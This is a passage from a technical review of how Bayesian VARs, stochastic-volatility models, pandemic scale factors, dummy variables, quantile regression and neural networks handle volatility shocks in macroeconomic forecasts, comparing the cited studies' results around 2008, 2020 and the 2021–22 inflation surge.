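Variable order matters less here than in the small VARs that Arias and colleagues studied. Carriero and colleagues tried 640 random orders of their 16 series at four dates between December 2019 and March 2021, and the SVO forecast distributions were usually very similar.

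Quarterly data from before the pandemic also favour an outlier component. In the comparison of large VARs described earlier, Chan added one to the triangular model, and this version had the highest marginal likelihood with 7, 15 and 30 variables. Later models include it as a standard option. *Large Bayesian Tensor VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Chan and Qi, 2024) allows for it in VARs with 40 quarterly series. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale factors in a monthly model that covers recessions and bank failures.

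### Letting the data choose the shape of the shocks

SVO assumes that outliers multiply volatility by between 2 and 20. Huber and Koop assume much less about the distribution. In their order-invariant model, the error variance of variable i in quarter t has two parts:

σᵢ²(cluster in quarter t) + ωᵢ(t)

The second part is ordinary stochastic volatility and drifts slowly. The first depends on which cluster the quarter belongs to. Each cluster has its own means, variances and correlations, and the clusters in successive quarters are independent, so this part of the variance can jump in one quarter and fall back in the next. Differences in the means also allow asymmetric shocks. The prior is a Dirichlet process, which sets no fixed limit on the number of clusters, and the model estimates from the data how many to use.

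Huber and Koop fitted a version without stochastic volatility to seven US series from 1960 to early 2022. The estimated probability of exactly four clusters was 95 percent. One cluster covers most quarters, and another covers turbulent periods, including the early 1970s, the years around 1980 and the financial crisis. The other two occur only in the pandemic.

A forecaster in early 2020 could not have used the two pandemic clusters. With about 240 quarters of data and Huber and Koop's prior mean of 0.5 for the parameter that controls new clusters, the prior probability that a quarter starts a new cluster is 0.5/239.5, or 0.2 percent. The method describes the pandemic well in hindsight, but before the first large error it assigns only a small probability to a new kind of event.

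Huber and Koop tested forecasts from 1977 to early 2022. The table shows the average log score of the model with the flexible distribution minus that of the same model with a normal distribution. Both models have stochastic volatility.

| Variables in the VAR | Growth, 1 quarter | Unemployment, 1 quarter | Inflation, 1 quarter | Growth, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year | Inflation, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
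| 4 | −0.04 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 7 | −0.24 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 28 | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Huber and Koop's conclusion that the flexible version almost always forecasts better is too strong for the log scores of the models with SV. Among those models, the flexible version had worse scores for growth one quarter ahead in VARs of every size. Its clear gains are for unemployment. In the seven-variable VAR, an average gain of 1.24 over 181 quarters adds up to about 225 log points, and a few pandemic quarters could have produced most of that.

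Huber and Koop's charts of cumulative scores support this reading. The flexible models gained mainly during the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calm periods, only the four-variable version beat their benchmark, a 28-variable VAR with SV and normal shocks.

SV added little once the model included the clusters. In the seven-variable VAR, it improved the one-quarter log scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. Clusters that switch independently each quarter may therefore capture much of what SV does, at least in a sample with such large shocks. Huber and Koop still keep SV because independent clusters are less able to follow gradual changes in volatility.

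### Tests on data after 2020

A test that starts after the spring of 2020 shows whether the pandemic left SV forecasts too wide. In *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026), Shang, Wang and Woźniak forecast ten quarterly US series, including output, government spending, wages and prices. Their first forecast uses data up to the end of 2020, and the last outcomes they forecast are for the third quarter of 2025.

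The table shows average log scores for all ten series together in the triangular VARs. Log variance is mean-reverting in both SV versions. The first uses an inverse-gamma prior on φ, and the second uses a gamma prior, which allows values near zero.

| Volatility | Normal errors, 1 quarter | Student-t errors, 1 quarter | Normal errors, 4 quarters | Student-t errors, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
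| Constant | −15.08 | −14.11 | −18.23 | −17.21 |
| SV, inverse-gamma prior | −13.21 | −13.41 | −17.11 | −17.63 |
| SV, gamma prior | −13.08 | −13.26 | −16.99 | −17.11 |

Student-t errors improved the constant-variance model by about one log point at both horizons but made the SV models slightly worse. Across the study's SV specifications, normal errors scored better in all six matched pairs one quarter ahead and in four of six pairs four quarters ahead. Shang and colleagues report that Student-t models did better on average, but that average includes constant-variance models, which benefited greatly from fat tails.

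If the SV model's intervals had stayed far too wide after 2020, Student-t errors should have helped, since they let the model attribute part of the pandemic's shocks to fat tails instead of to lasting volatility. The results suggest that any remaining excess width did little harm to the forecasts. But the test has only 19 outcomes one quarter ahead and includes no SVO or SVO-t model. Mean reversion in volatility would also have narrowed these intervals sooner than a random walk.

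The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 caused a different problem, because inflation exceeded forecasts for many months in a row. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-$\pi^*$*, compared forecasting models for US consumer price inflation, re-estimating them every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Stock and Watson's model, which has SV in both trend and noise, forecast less accurately than a neural network that links trend inflation to economic indicators. A simple autoregression did about as well as the neural network.

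The size of the inflation surprise suggests why changing the variance alone would not have been enough. In early 2021, the forecast for inflation over the next year was 2.2 percent in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and close to 4 percent from the neural network. Actual inflation was 7.3 percent. An interval centred on 2.2 would have needed a half-width of more than 5 percentage points to include it. A one-month outlier component is particularly unsuited to such an episode because it models large surprises as temporary and unrelated to one another.

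In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) tracked when forecast distributions stopped matching outcomes. Their test works like a series of bets against the forecasts. The bettor starts with one unit of money and uses past misses to decide where to bet next. If the forecasts are right, the bettor can't expect to gain, so a hundredfold gain on one-month forecasts is strong evidence against them.

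The study covers the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, with data to April 2025. Bayesian VARs with normal forecast distributions gave forecast intervals that were too narrow, especially for the United States in the financial crisis and for the euro area in the post-pandemic surge. Simple autoregressions were generally well calibrated in the same test, so a VAR's intervals can be too narrow for reasons other than a slow response to volatility. The comparison does not include stochastic volatility.

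Other evidence from Europe is more favourable to SV but cannot separate its effect from that of fat-tailed errors. *Inflation Forecasting in Turbulent Times* (2024) examines euro area countries that relied heavily on Russian energy. VARs with either SV or Student-t errors had better log scores than the competing models in every country.

Most of these models also widen forecast intervals equally on both sides, although the inflation risk in 2021 was mainly upward. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025) let the skewness of the shocks change over time along with their volatility, so one tail of the distribution can grow more than the other. In quarterly US and British data, they found that changes in skewness often affected output, inflation and credit spreads more than changes in volatility did.

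## When the forecaster tells the model which data are abnormal

By April 2020 macroeconomic forecasters knew that the economy had become far more volatile and in which month the change had begun. A forecaster who knows the date can enter it by hand and use the data only to estimate the size of the change. Lenza and Primiceri (2020) proposed a simple way to do this in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*. Their study appeared in a journal in 2022, but the numbers here come from the August 2020 working paper.

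### A scale factor for each abnormal month

The model is a VAR with constant variance, except that one factor, s, multiplies the volatility of every variable:

y(t) = c + B₁·y(t−1) + … + Bₚ·y(t−p) + s(t)·e(t)

Here y(t) contains all the variables, and e(t) has the same covariance matrix in every month. The factor s is 1 until February 2020 and takes separate values in March, April and May. In the j-th month after May it is

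s = 1 + (s_May − 1)·ρʲ

so the excess over normal volatility shrinks by a constant proportion each month, 20 percent if ρ is 0.8.

Estimation is easy because dividing both sides of the VAR by s(t) gives an ordinary VAR in rescaled data. A month with s = 20 then has little effect on the estimates, since its squared errors get 1/400 of the normal weight.

All the variables help to estimate s. If ten errors, measured in normal standard deviations and adjusted for their correlations, have an average square of 400, s is about 20. One month of data on ten variables determines s to within about 25 percent, whereas a single squared error leaves volatility uncertain by a factor of about three.

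The prior also allows very large changes. It gives a probability of 1/x that s exceeds x, so a factor above 10 has a prior probability of 10 percent. In a random-walk SV model with φ = 0.04, a tenfold rise in one period would be a step of 23 standard deviations.

Lenza and Primiceri fitted the model to monthly US data on unemployment, employment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. Their estimates of s were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May.

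### The effect on forecast intervals

Data that end in May contain no information about how fast volatility will subside afterwards, so only the prior on ρ determined the width of the forecast intervals. Lenza and Primiceri centred this prior on 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. That leaves a wide range of plausible intervals, as the table shows for a May factor of 20.

| ρ | s in June 2020 | s in November 2020 | s in May 2021 | s in May 2022 |
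|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 11.1 | 6.4 | 2.5 |

Lenza and Primiceri compared this model with two simpler treatments of the pandemic months. Treating the months as ordinary data produced explosive and meaningless results. Dropping them produced almost the same estimated dynamics as using the scale factors, so Lenza and Primiceri consider dropping the months acceptable for estimating coefficients.

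"How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020" rejects dropping the pandemic data when forecasting, because doing so "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The paper forecasts consumption, employment and prices on the assumption that unemployment would follow the consensus projection of June 2020. The short-run forecast intervals for consumption were much narrower without the pandemic data than with them, and probably too narrow. If volatility in June really was 16 times normal, a 68 percent interval of normal width would have covered only 5 percent of outcomes.

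The method does not help with the first large error, since s was still 1 in any forecast made before March. April would also have been difficult for a forecaster with data only through March. If April had its own factor, its size would have come only from the prior, and the 68 percent interval would have been about 2.5 times as wide as normal. If volatility had instead decayed from the March estimate at 20 percent a month, the interval would have been about 14 times as wide as normal. The April factor turned out to be 70. Lenza and Primiceri could choose to give exactly three months their own factors only after seeing all three.

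### Dummy variables and dropped months

A dummy variable is one that equals 1 in a chosen month and 0 in all others, so its coefficient absorbs whatever was unusual about that month. Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), in *Pandemic Priors*, adds one for each month from March to August 2020:

y(t) = c + d(t) + B₁·y(t−1) + … + Bₚ·y(t−p) + e(t)

where d(t) is zero outside those six months. The prior for d(t) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/θ times normal volatility. A small θ lets the dummy absorb nearly the whole surprise, and a large θ forces it towards zero, which leaves an ordinary VAR.

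This method is similar to Lenza and Primiceri's, though it looks different. In a dummied month, the unexplained part of the data is d + e, and its variance is 1 + 1/θ² times the normal variance. For estimating the coefficients, the dummy is therefore equivalent to a scale factor of √(1 + 1/θ²). Cascaldi-Garcia chose θ = 0.05 by maximising the marginal likelihood on eight US monthly series from 1975 to 2022. This is equivalent to a scale factor of 20, well within the range of Lenza and Primiceri's estimates.

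In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) recommend the simplest treatment, which is to leave March to June 2020 out of the estimation. This corresponds to giving those months an infinite scale factor.

| Treatment | Months treated | Equivalent scale factor | Weight of squared errors | Volatility in later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
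| Lenza and Primiceri | March to May, then decay | 17, 70, 20 | 1/289, 1/4,900, 1/400 | Declines gradually |
| Cascaldi-Garcia, θ = 0.05 | March to August | 20 | 1/401 | Normal |
| Schorfheide and Song | March to June | Infinite | 0 | Normal |

Given such small weights, the three methods should produce similar coefficients. Cascaldi-Garcia used each to estimate the effects of a rise in corporate credit risk and got nearly the same results. With the dummies, employment took nine months to fall by about 0.15 percent, compared with only two months in an ordinary VAR.

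The choice also affected forecasts made long after the pandemic shock. At the end of 2022, the ordinary VAR predicted that unemployment would reach about 4.5 percent in a year, while the VAR with dummies predicted about 4 percent, with much narrower intervals. The actual rate was just under 4 percent. A February 2024 revision of *Pandemic Priors* adds an out-of-sample comparison and reports that its method forecasts more accurately than the alternatives.

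Cascaldi-Garcia objects to a common scale factor because the pandemic did not affect all variables equally. US share prices fell by 19 percent in March 2020, about as much as in October 2008. If their normal monthly volatility is 4 percent, a factor of 17 implies a volatility of 68 percent. But a single θ has the same drawback because, although the estimated dummies differ between variables, a given month has the same low weight for every variable, including those that behaved normally.

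A forecaster can also add measures of the pandemic to the VAR. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19*, found that including such indicators as exogenous variables restored the VAR's pre-pandemic responses to shocks. Unlike a dummy, an indicator can rise again in a second wave, but the forecaster also has to predict its path.

### Forecasts published during the pandemic

Schorfheide and Song's evidence is unusually good in that they published their forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. Their VAR has a constant variance and combines eight monthly and three quarterly US series. They estimated it on data up to January 2020 but started each forecast from the latest figures. Carriero and colleagues' missing-data model, by contrast, also replaced extreme values at the start of the forecast.

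In April 2020 the model's median forecast was that GDP would fall 2.8 percent in the second quarter, but it fell 9.4 percent. A month later the forecasts were far too pessimistic, putting GDP 15 to 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021. These forecasts used coefficients estimated without the pandemic data, which implied that the April collapse would last as long as a typical shock. Including the pandemic data in the estimation made the forecasts even more pessimistic, with the median for late 2020 falling to 40 percent below the pre-pandemic level.

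From July 2020, the central forecasts were about as accurate as those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the intervals were less reliable. Unemployment fell faster than the July forecast implied and moved outside the 90 percent band, and consumption in the second quarter of 2021 was outside the band published in December.

Schorfheide and Song also used Lenza and Primiceri's scale factors for the forecasts made in January and July 2021. The central forecasts for unemployment and inflation were similar to those from the other treatments, but the intervals were much wider, and Schorfheide and Song considered the GDP band unreasonable. The intervals were wide because the estimate of ρ was high. With a scale factor of 20 in May 2020, volatility in January 2021 would still be 4 times normal if ρ were 0.8, and 9 times normal if it were 0.9.

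The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different dates. Lenza and Primiceri were writing in the summer of 2020, when an immediate return to normal volatility was implausible. Carriero and colleagues' results support them, since treating outliers as missing still did 66 log points worse than standard SV between July 2020 and February 2021. By 2021 the greater danger was probably that the intervals would be too wide. But Schorfheide and Song's evidence that they were too wide is weak, because they judged the width from charts of a few forecasts without calculating coverage. In the 2024 journal version, Schorfheide and Song repeated their advice about dropping the data.

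The assumption that volatility decays smoothly can also be wrong. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) applies a similar scale factor to the common shocks in a euro area model. Volatility jumped in the first two quarters of 2020 and rose again in the first quarter of 2021. A factor that only declines cannot reproduce that second rise. The estimated decay parameter was about 0.98, so half of the excess volatility would remain after 34 periods. The second rise may partly explain why the estimated decay was so slow.

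Lenza and Primiceri noted that a second wave might require them to extend the model. Without an extension, the forecasts allow for no new jump in s. With ρ = 0.8, s is back to 1.1 by May 2022, so a shock ten times the normal size in that month would be an error of nine standard deviations. Forecasts that use dummies or drop months have the same weakness once the treated period ends.

A benchmark defined by hand-picked dates also did worse than SV in a longer comparison by Shang and Woźniak (2026), although a few pandemic months could account for most of the gap.

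### Could forecasters have done this in autumn 2008?

In 2008 the date was much less obvious. Money markets had been under strain since August 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers failed in September. The committee that dates US recessions announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier.

An early guess at the date of the break could have been useless by the time it mattered. Federal Reserve policymakers were already reporting unusually high uncertainty in October 2007. If a forecaster had dated the break to that month and let the excess volatility decay by 20 percent a month, less than a tenth of it would have remained when Lehman failed.

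Lehman's failure was a reasonable date to choose at the time, and a false alarm would have done little harm. If ten variables had errors of exactly normal size in the chosen month, the estimated factor would be about 1.25, which is slightly too high because the prior excludes values below one. If volatility had tripled, one month of data would have been enough to show it. So a forecaster willing to act on judgement could have widened the intervals within a month or two, sooner than with quarterly SV. However, as with any common volatility, the inflation intervals would have widened needlessly.

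A statistical test would probably not have prompted the decision to use dummies. Cascaldi-Garcia checked every six-month window since 1975 to see whether the data favoured dummies that absorb almost everything (θ = 0.001) over an ordinary VAR. They did so only in windows starting between November 2019 and April 2020. The evidence shifted towards the dummies around 2008, but not far enough to favour them. The test was also run in hindsight, on data up to 2022, and a window starting in September 2008 would not have been complete until February 2009.

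The test is also insensitive to moderate changes. With θ = 0.001, the equivalent scale factor is 1,000, which carries a penalty of log 1,000, or 6.9 log points, for each variable and month. An ordinary VAR loses k²/2 points on an error of k standard deviations, so the dummies score better only if errors are typically almost four times their normal size. For errors three times the normal size, a scale factor of 3 would score 2.9 points higher than the ordinary VAR per variable and month, but the test does not include that option.

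A forecaster could avoid choosing a date by giving every month its own scale factor. In one model, Carriero and colleagues did roughly this by adding a single outlier factor for all 16 series to ordinary SV, and they found virtually no outliers before the pandemic. In their monthly data, the 2008 crisis therefore looked more like a rise in volatility that SV could follow than like the sudden break of March 2020.

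## Using economic indicators to widen intervals before large errors occur

SV and GARCH models both estimate volatility from past forecast errors, an approach that Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023) call reactive in *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*. A proactive model also uses data, such as credit spreads or share prices, that may change before the first large error. The survey model described earlier uses forecast revisions for this purpose.

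An indicator can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose volatility is 3 in 10 percent of quarters and 1 in the rest, and an indicator gives a warning before half of the turbulent quarters and 5 percent of the calm ones. After a warning, the probability of turbulence is 53 percent, and the 68 percent interval widens from ±1.10 to ±1.83. In turbulent quarters that follow a warning, this raises coverage from 29 to 46 percent. In calm quarters that follow a false alarm, the wider interval covers 93 percent of outcomes.

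### Quantile regression on financial conditions

The best-known indicator of this kind is a financial conditions index, which combines measures of market risk, borrowing and credit quality. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) used the index published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago to forecast the distribution of US GDP growth. Their method, quantile regression, fits a separate equation for each percentile of growth. For the 5th percentile it is

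q(t) = a + b·growth(t) + c·F(t)

where F is the financial conditions index and higher values mean tighter conditions. The forecaster chooses a, b and c to minimise a lopsided penalty. An outcome above q costs 0.05 for each point of distance, and an outcome below q costs 0.95. Raising q slightly therefore increases the total penalty if more than 5 percent of outcomes are below it, and reduces the penalty if fewer are. The minimum leaves about 5 percent of outcomes below the line.

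Adrian and colleagues found that the low percentiles of growth fall when financial conditions tighten, while the high percentiles hardly change. For example, the 5th percentile might fall from −1 to −4 percent while the 95th stays near 6. They fitted a skewed Student-t distribution to a few percentiles to produce a density forecast. Research on these forecasts is called "growth-at-risk".

The low percentiles are hard to estimate. In a sample of 160 quarters, only about eight outcomes fall below the 5th percentile, and many of them probably come from the same few recessions. Forecasters can therefore use only a small number of indicators at a time.

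### A lower centre and a wider interval

In a 2020 working paper, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino pointed out that the percentiles of a symmetric distribution also move unequally if its mean falls when its volatility rises. Unequal movement therefore does not prove that the distribution is skewed.

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the 5th and 95th percentiles are m − 1.645s and m + 1.645s. With a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2, they are −0.79 and 5.79. If the standard deviation rises to 3 and the mean falls to 0.86, the 95th percentile is still 5.79, but the 5th falls to −4.08. The downside risk is much larger, although the distribution is still symmetric.

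Carriero, Clark and Marcellino found that VARs with SV captured downside risk to output about as well as quantile regression. A VAR that includes financial variables can lower its central growth forecast when credit spreads rise. If the variables share a common volatility, large errors in the financial variables can also widen the interval for growth before a large error in growth itself occurs. An ordinary SV model can therefore provide some of the warning that a quantile regression draws from financial conditions.

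### Do financial conditions improve the forecasts?

The strongest evidence against growth-at-risk forecasts comes from *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021), which compared them with GARCH forecasts out of sample for 24 OECD countries. The growth-at-risk forecasts, which used quantile regressions on financial conditions and other risk indicators, performed about as well as the GARCH models. If anything, the standard GARCH(1,1) was more accurate.

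The 2008 crisis hit most of the 24 countries at the same time, so they are not 24 independent tests. The result is still a serious problem for the claim that financial indicators give usable early warnings. If they did, quantile regressions should have had a clear advantage in that crisis.

Other studies disagree about how much the indicators add. According to *Cross sectional dependence in growth at risk*, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2020) found that financial variables added no information for predicting the distribution of growth. Reichlin and colleagues (2020) found that credit spreads and other market prices gave little advance warning, but that borrowing outside the financial sector gave early signals of downside risk.

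Indicators can also fit past crises well without helping to forecast the next one. Alessandri, Del Vecchio and Miglietta (2019), in *Financial conditions and ‘growth at risk’ in Italy*, used the turbulent years from 2008 to 2012 as a test. Spikes in financial distress typically came before economic contractions, but they described using this relationship for out-of-sample forecasts as "not trivial".

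More favourable evidence comes from *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, in which Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella use a score-driven model that lets the skewness of the growth forecast change over time. Their US growth forecasts became skewed towards bad outcomes before and during recessions, often after financial conditions had worsened. Their out-of-sample forecasts improved on standard benchmarks. But the model also updates its parameters after each error, so the improvement does not show how much the financial indicators contributed.

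### Adding indicators to stochastic volatility

A forecaster can keep SV and let an indicator shift the hidden variance:

log λ(t+1) = μ + ρ·[log λ(t) − μ] + d·x(t) + v(t+1)

Here x is the indicator, measured in standard deviations from its average, and d is its effect on log variance. If d is 0.5 and credit spreads rise by two standard deviations, log variance rises by 1 and volatility by 65 percent in the next quarter. With the usual φ of 0.04, standard SV would raise its estimate that much only after a forecast error of about 4.6 standard deviations.

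Caldara, Scotti and Zhong (2021) studied GDP growth and corporate credit spreads together in a VAR with stochastic volatility. They found that uncertainty about the two tends to rise at the same time, especially around crises.

The difficulty is estimating d. If volatility depended only on x, 160 quarters of data would give an estimate of d with a standard error of about 0.11. But most of this precision may come from a few episodes, because financial indicators stay close to normal for years and then move a lot. If x was 3 in each of 12 crisis quarters, those quarters would supply two-thirds of the information about d. Anything else that raised volatility in the same crises would then distort the estimate.

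### Volatility that changes the central forecast

In volatility-in-mean models, volatility also affects the level of the variable:

y(t) = (terms from past values) + β·√λ(t) + √λ(t)·z(t)

If β is negative, higher volatility lowers the central forecast and widens the interval, so downside risk grows faster than upside risk. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (Hiraki, Chib and Omori, 2026) adds this effect to a factor SV model of 20 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2024.

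The estimates of β were clearly negative for GDP growth, consumption, industrial production and employment, but close to zero or very uncertain for inflation and interest rates. The estimate for GDP growth was −0.19. The part of GDP growth's volatility not due to the common factors is normally about 0.44 standard deviations of growth, so doubling it would lower the central forecast by only 0.08 standard deviations.

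Hiraki and colleagues compared their models' one-quarter-ahead forecasts with those of a 20-variable VAR with SV. The table shows the percentage reduction in squared forecast error relative to that VAR, so negative numbers mean worse forecasts. In every version in the table, the factors depend on their own past.

| Variable | 2008–2009, without mean effect | 2008–2009, with mean effect | 2020–2021, without mean effect | 2020–2021, with mean effect |
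|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −15.6 | −13.8 | −11.6 | −11.6 |
| Unemployment | −7.3 | −5.2 | −15.4 | −13.9 |
| Consumer inflation | 6.4 | 5.7 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| Federal funds rate | 56.8 | 52.1 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| 5-year Treasury spread | 76.4 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 63.6 |

The large gains for interest rates are almost the same with and without the mean effect, so they must come from the other differences between these models and the benchmark, mainly the factors. Adding the mean effect improved the forecast for 10 of the 20 series in 2008–2009, 10 in 2020–2021 and only six in the other years since 2000.

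Hiraki and colleagues conclude that the mean effect matters most in turbulent periods. They cite earlier studies, including Davidson, Hou and Koop (2025), that also found better forecasts when uncertainty was high. In their density forecasts from the pandemic, a version with the mean effect scored best for the federal funds rate and the 3-month Treasury spread. But the squared errors give little support for a general gain, and each crisis period contains only eight quarters.

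The choice of factors made a much larger difference. When the factors did not depend on their own past, the squared error for GDP growth was more than twice the benchmark's in 2008–2009 but about 6 percent below it in 2020–2021. A forecaster who chose between the versions based on 2008 would have picked the less accurate one for GDP in 2020.

These models also do not widen their intervals before the first large error, because they still infer volatility from errors. Most of the factor models had worse density scores than the benchmark at the start of the 2008 crisis, although for interest rates and prices they generally overtook it within a few quarters. Unlike standard SV, which responds equally to good and bad surprises, the versions in the table take account of an error's direction, and an unexpected fall in real activity tends to raise volatility in the following quarter.

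### Neural networks that forecast the variance

A neural network can use hundreds of indicators, whereas quantile regression can handle only a few. The network designed by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues takes two quarters of values from a large database of US series, plus time trends, and produces a central forecast m and a variance s². Both outputs share the network's first layers, which then split into two branches that the designers call hemispheres.

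Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum over all quarters of

[y(t+1) − m(t)]²/s²(t) + log s²(t)

Apart from constants, this is minus twice the log score of a normal forecast. The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the forecast variance, and the second penalises a large variance. For an error of 2, the total is 4.00 if s² is 1, 2.39 if s² is 4 and 3.02 if s² is 16. For a single quarter, the total is lowest when s² equals the squared error, but the network has to predict s² from data available beforehand.

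The indicators allow the forecast variance to rise before a large error. The network can also learn to react to errors, because its inputs include recent outcomes and the data needed to reconstruct earlier forecasts. The time trends allow for slow changes such as the Great Moderation.

A large network can overfit its training data until its errors there are close to zero. It can then lower the penalty without limit by shrinking the variance, which would make its intervals for new data far too narrow.

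Goulet Coulombe and colleagues prevent this by using held-out errors, from quarters that a network did not see in training. They proceed in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network that produces only central forecasts, and calculate its average squared held-out error.
2. Train 1,000 two-branch networks, with the average of s² fixed at that value. Each uses a random 80 percent of the sample, drawn in blocks of eight quarters. The networks can learn when volatility is relatively high or low, but cannot shrink all the variances together.
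3. For each quarter, average the forecasts of the roughly 200 networks that did not train on it, and use the resulting errors to recalibrate the variance.

The recalibration is a regression of the log of the squared held-out error on the log of the forecast variance:

log e²(t) = ζ₀ + ζ₁·log s²(t) + ξ(t)

The new variance is the exponential of the fitted value, multiplied by the average of exp(ξ). The multiplication is necessary because the exponential of an average log is smaller than the average squared error. For normal errors, the correction factor is about 3.6. If ζ₁ is 0.5, the networks' estimated changes in volatility were too large, and a ninefold rise in variance is reduced to a threefold one. If ζ₁ is zero, the indicators and past errors had no predictive value, and the new variance is constant.

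This procedure corrects the average exaggeration in the sample. It can't show how the network will behave when the indicators take values unlike those of any quarter in the sample.

### How much of the gain comes from better intervals

The table reverses the sign of the negative log scores in the slides by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, so higher is better. It compares US forecasts over 2007–2019 from the network and from an autoregression with SV. The last column is the log of the ratio of the two models' root mean squared errors. This is the score gap that the network's smaller central forecast errors alone would produce if each model had a constant interval width suited to its own errors.

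| Forecast | Network | Autoregression with SV | Gap | Gap from central forecasts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter | 3.93 | 3.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GDP growth, 4 quarters | 3.70 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 3.63 | 3.26 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Housing starts, 1 quarter | 1.14 | 1.15 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Better central forecasts could account for the network's entire lead in forecasting growth one quarter ahead. For housing starts, where the central forecasts were equally accurate, stochastic volatility scored slightly better. Its lead was larger when the sample included 2020–2022 (1.15 against 1.07).

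The four-quarter growth forecasts are better evidence that the two-branch network's variance estimates are useful. A conventional network with SV added to its errors had slightly more accurate central forecasts than the two-branch network but scored worse (3.54 versus 3.70). For inflation, the conventional network's central forecasts were about as accurate as the two-branch network's, and it scored better with either SV or GARCH.

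The slides also report how well each model's volatility predicted the size of its errors, using an R² that is negative when the predictions are worse than a constant. For growth one quarter ahead, the R² was 0.30 for the two-branch network and −0.23 for the autoregression with SV. For housing starts, SV did better, with 0.36 against the network's 0.14. The network's indicators therefore seem to help predict volatility for growth, but not for every series.

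The two-branch network had an unexpected advantage after the pandemic. When the growth sample includes 2021 and 2022 but leaves out 2020, its R² is 0.18, compared with −0.68 for the autoregression with SV, −1.57 for the conventional network with SV, and −3.82 for the conventional network with GARCH. The models that rely on past errors probably kept their intervals too wide after the enormous errors of 2020, while the two-branch network could use indicators that had returned to normal. In this case, the indicators probably helped more by narrowing intervals after the shock than by widening them before the first large error.

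The abstract of the 2026 journal version describes the network's mean and variance forecasts as consistently accurate for all variables and horizons. However, the network did not always beat SV, as the scores for housing starts and inflation show. Goulet Coulombe later re-examined the density forecasts with measures that compare a model's average gain with the size of its losses. He found that the network's gains were larger and more stable than its competitors', with fewer severe failures. He helped design the network, so an independent replication would be valuable.

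Results from another network are harder to apply to crises because the test covers only 25 quarters between 2013 and 2019, with no recession in which volatility could have risen sharply. *Learning Probability Distributions in Macroeconomics and Finance* (2022) compares a Bayesian VAR with a network that forecasts several percentiles. The network was significantly more accurate for GDP growth in only two of 30 comparisons, but it was significantly more accurate for the 90th percentile of inflation at all six horizons.

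### An inflation model that limits the speed of volatility

Montes-Galdón combines indicators with past errors in the US inflation model described earlier. A small neural network uses 122 monthly indicators and the absolute values of the last 12 forecast errors to produce a number ξ between −1 and 1. That number moves a volatility state, S:

S(t) = 0.995·S(t−1) + 0.1·ξ(t)

Volatility is a baseline multiplied by approximately exp(S), and a further limit keeps it between one-fifth and five times the baseline. Because ξ can't exceed 1, volatility can rise by at most about 10 percent a month. Starting from the baseline, it would take about eight months to double and nearly two years to quadruple.

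This limit prevents a single strange month from changing the volatility estimate much, and a fat-tailed Student-t error distribution accounts for the surprise instead. But the limit also slows the model's response to a genuine crisis. In 2008, the model's volatility peaked at 6.6 to 7.5 percentage points when it was trained to fit current inflation, compared with almost 10 in Stock and Watson's SV model. In April 2020, the limit prevented a one-month spike like the one in the SV model.

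When Montes-Galdón trained the model to forecast the next year's inflation instead, estimated volatility rose earlier in 2008. This is weak evidence of an early warning, because the network was trained on the whole sample, including the crisis. A forecaster in 2008 would have had to train it on earlier data.

In the out-of-sample test during the inflation surge, one-month-ahead forecasts from the versions with time-varying volatility had average log scores 0.13 to 0.19 higher than those from Stock and Watson's model. They also scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher than the autoregression, but that difference was not statistically significant. The test does not show whether the higher scores came from better intervals or better central forecasts, and its 36 forecasts do not cover 2008 or the spring of 2020.

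### The warnings available in 2008 and 2020

Financial indicators should have been useful in the 2008 crisis, because money markets came under strain more than a year before the largest errors in output forecasts. A model that linked volatility to credit conditions could have widened its intervals in time.

A forecaster in 2007 would have struggled to estimate how much to widen intervals in response to financial stress. The data did not yet include the crisis, and the Great Moderation had few examples of financial trouble followed by a deep recession. Adding 2008 to the data produces a larger estimated effect, but the model's apparent warning for that year partly reflects hindsight.

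Financial conditions gave almost no warning in early 2020. US share prices reached a record on 19 February, and markets fell only as the virus spread outside China. Data to the end of 2019 gave a quarterly model no basis for widening its intervals for the first half of 2020. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues left 2020 out of their growth scores, so those scores are not evidence that their network would have done better.

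Several indicators had moved by late March 2020. New claims for unemployment benefits reached about 3.3 million in the week to 21 March, almost five times the previous record. That figure came out on 26 March, six weeks before the first estimate of April employment. A monthly model that used weekly data could therefore have widened its interval for April in advance.

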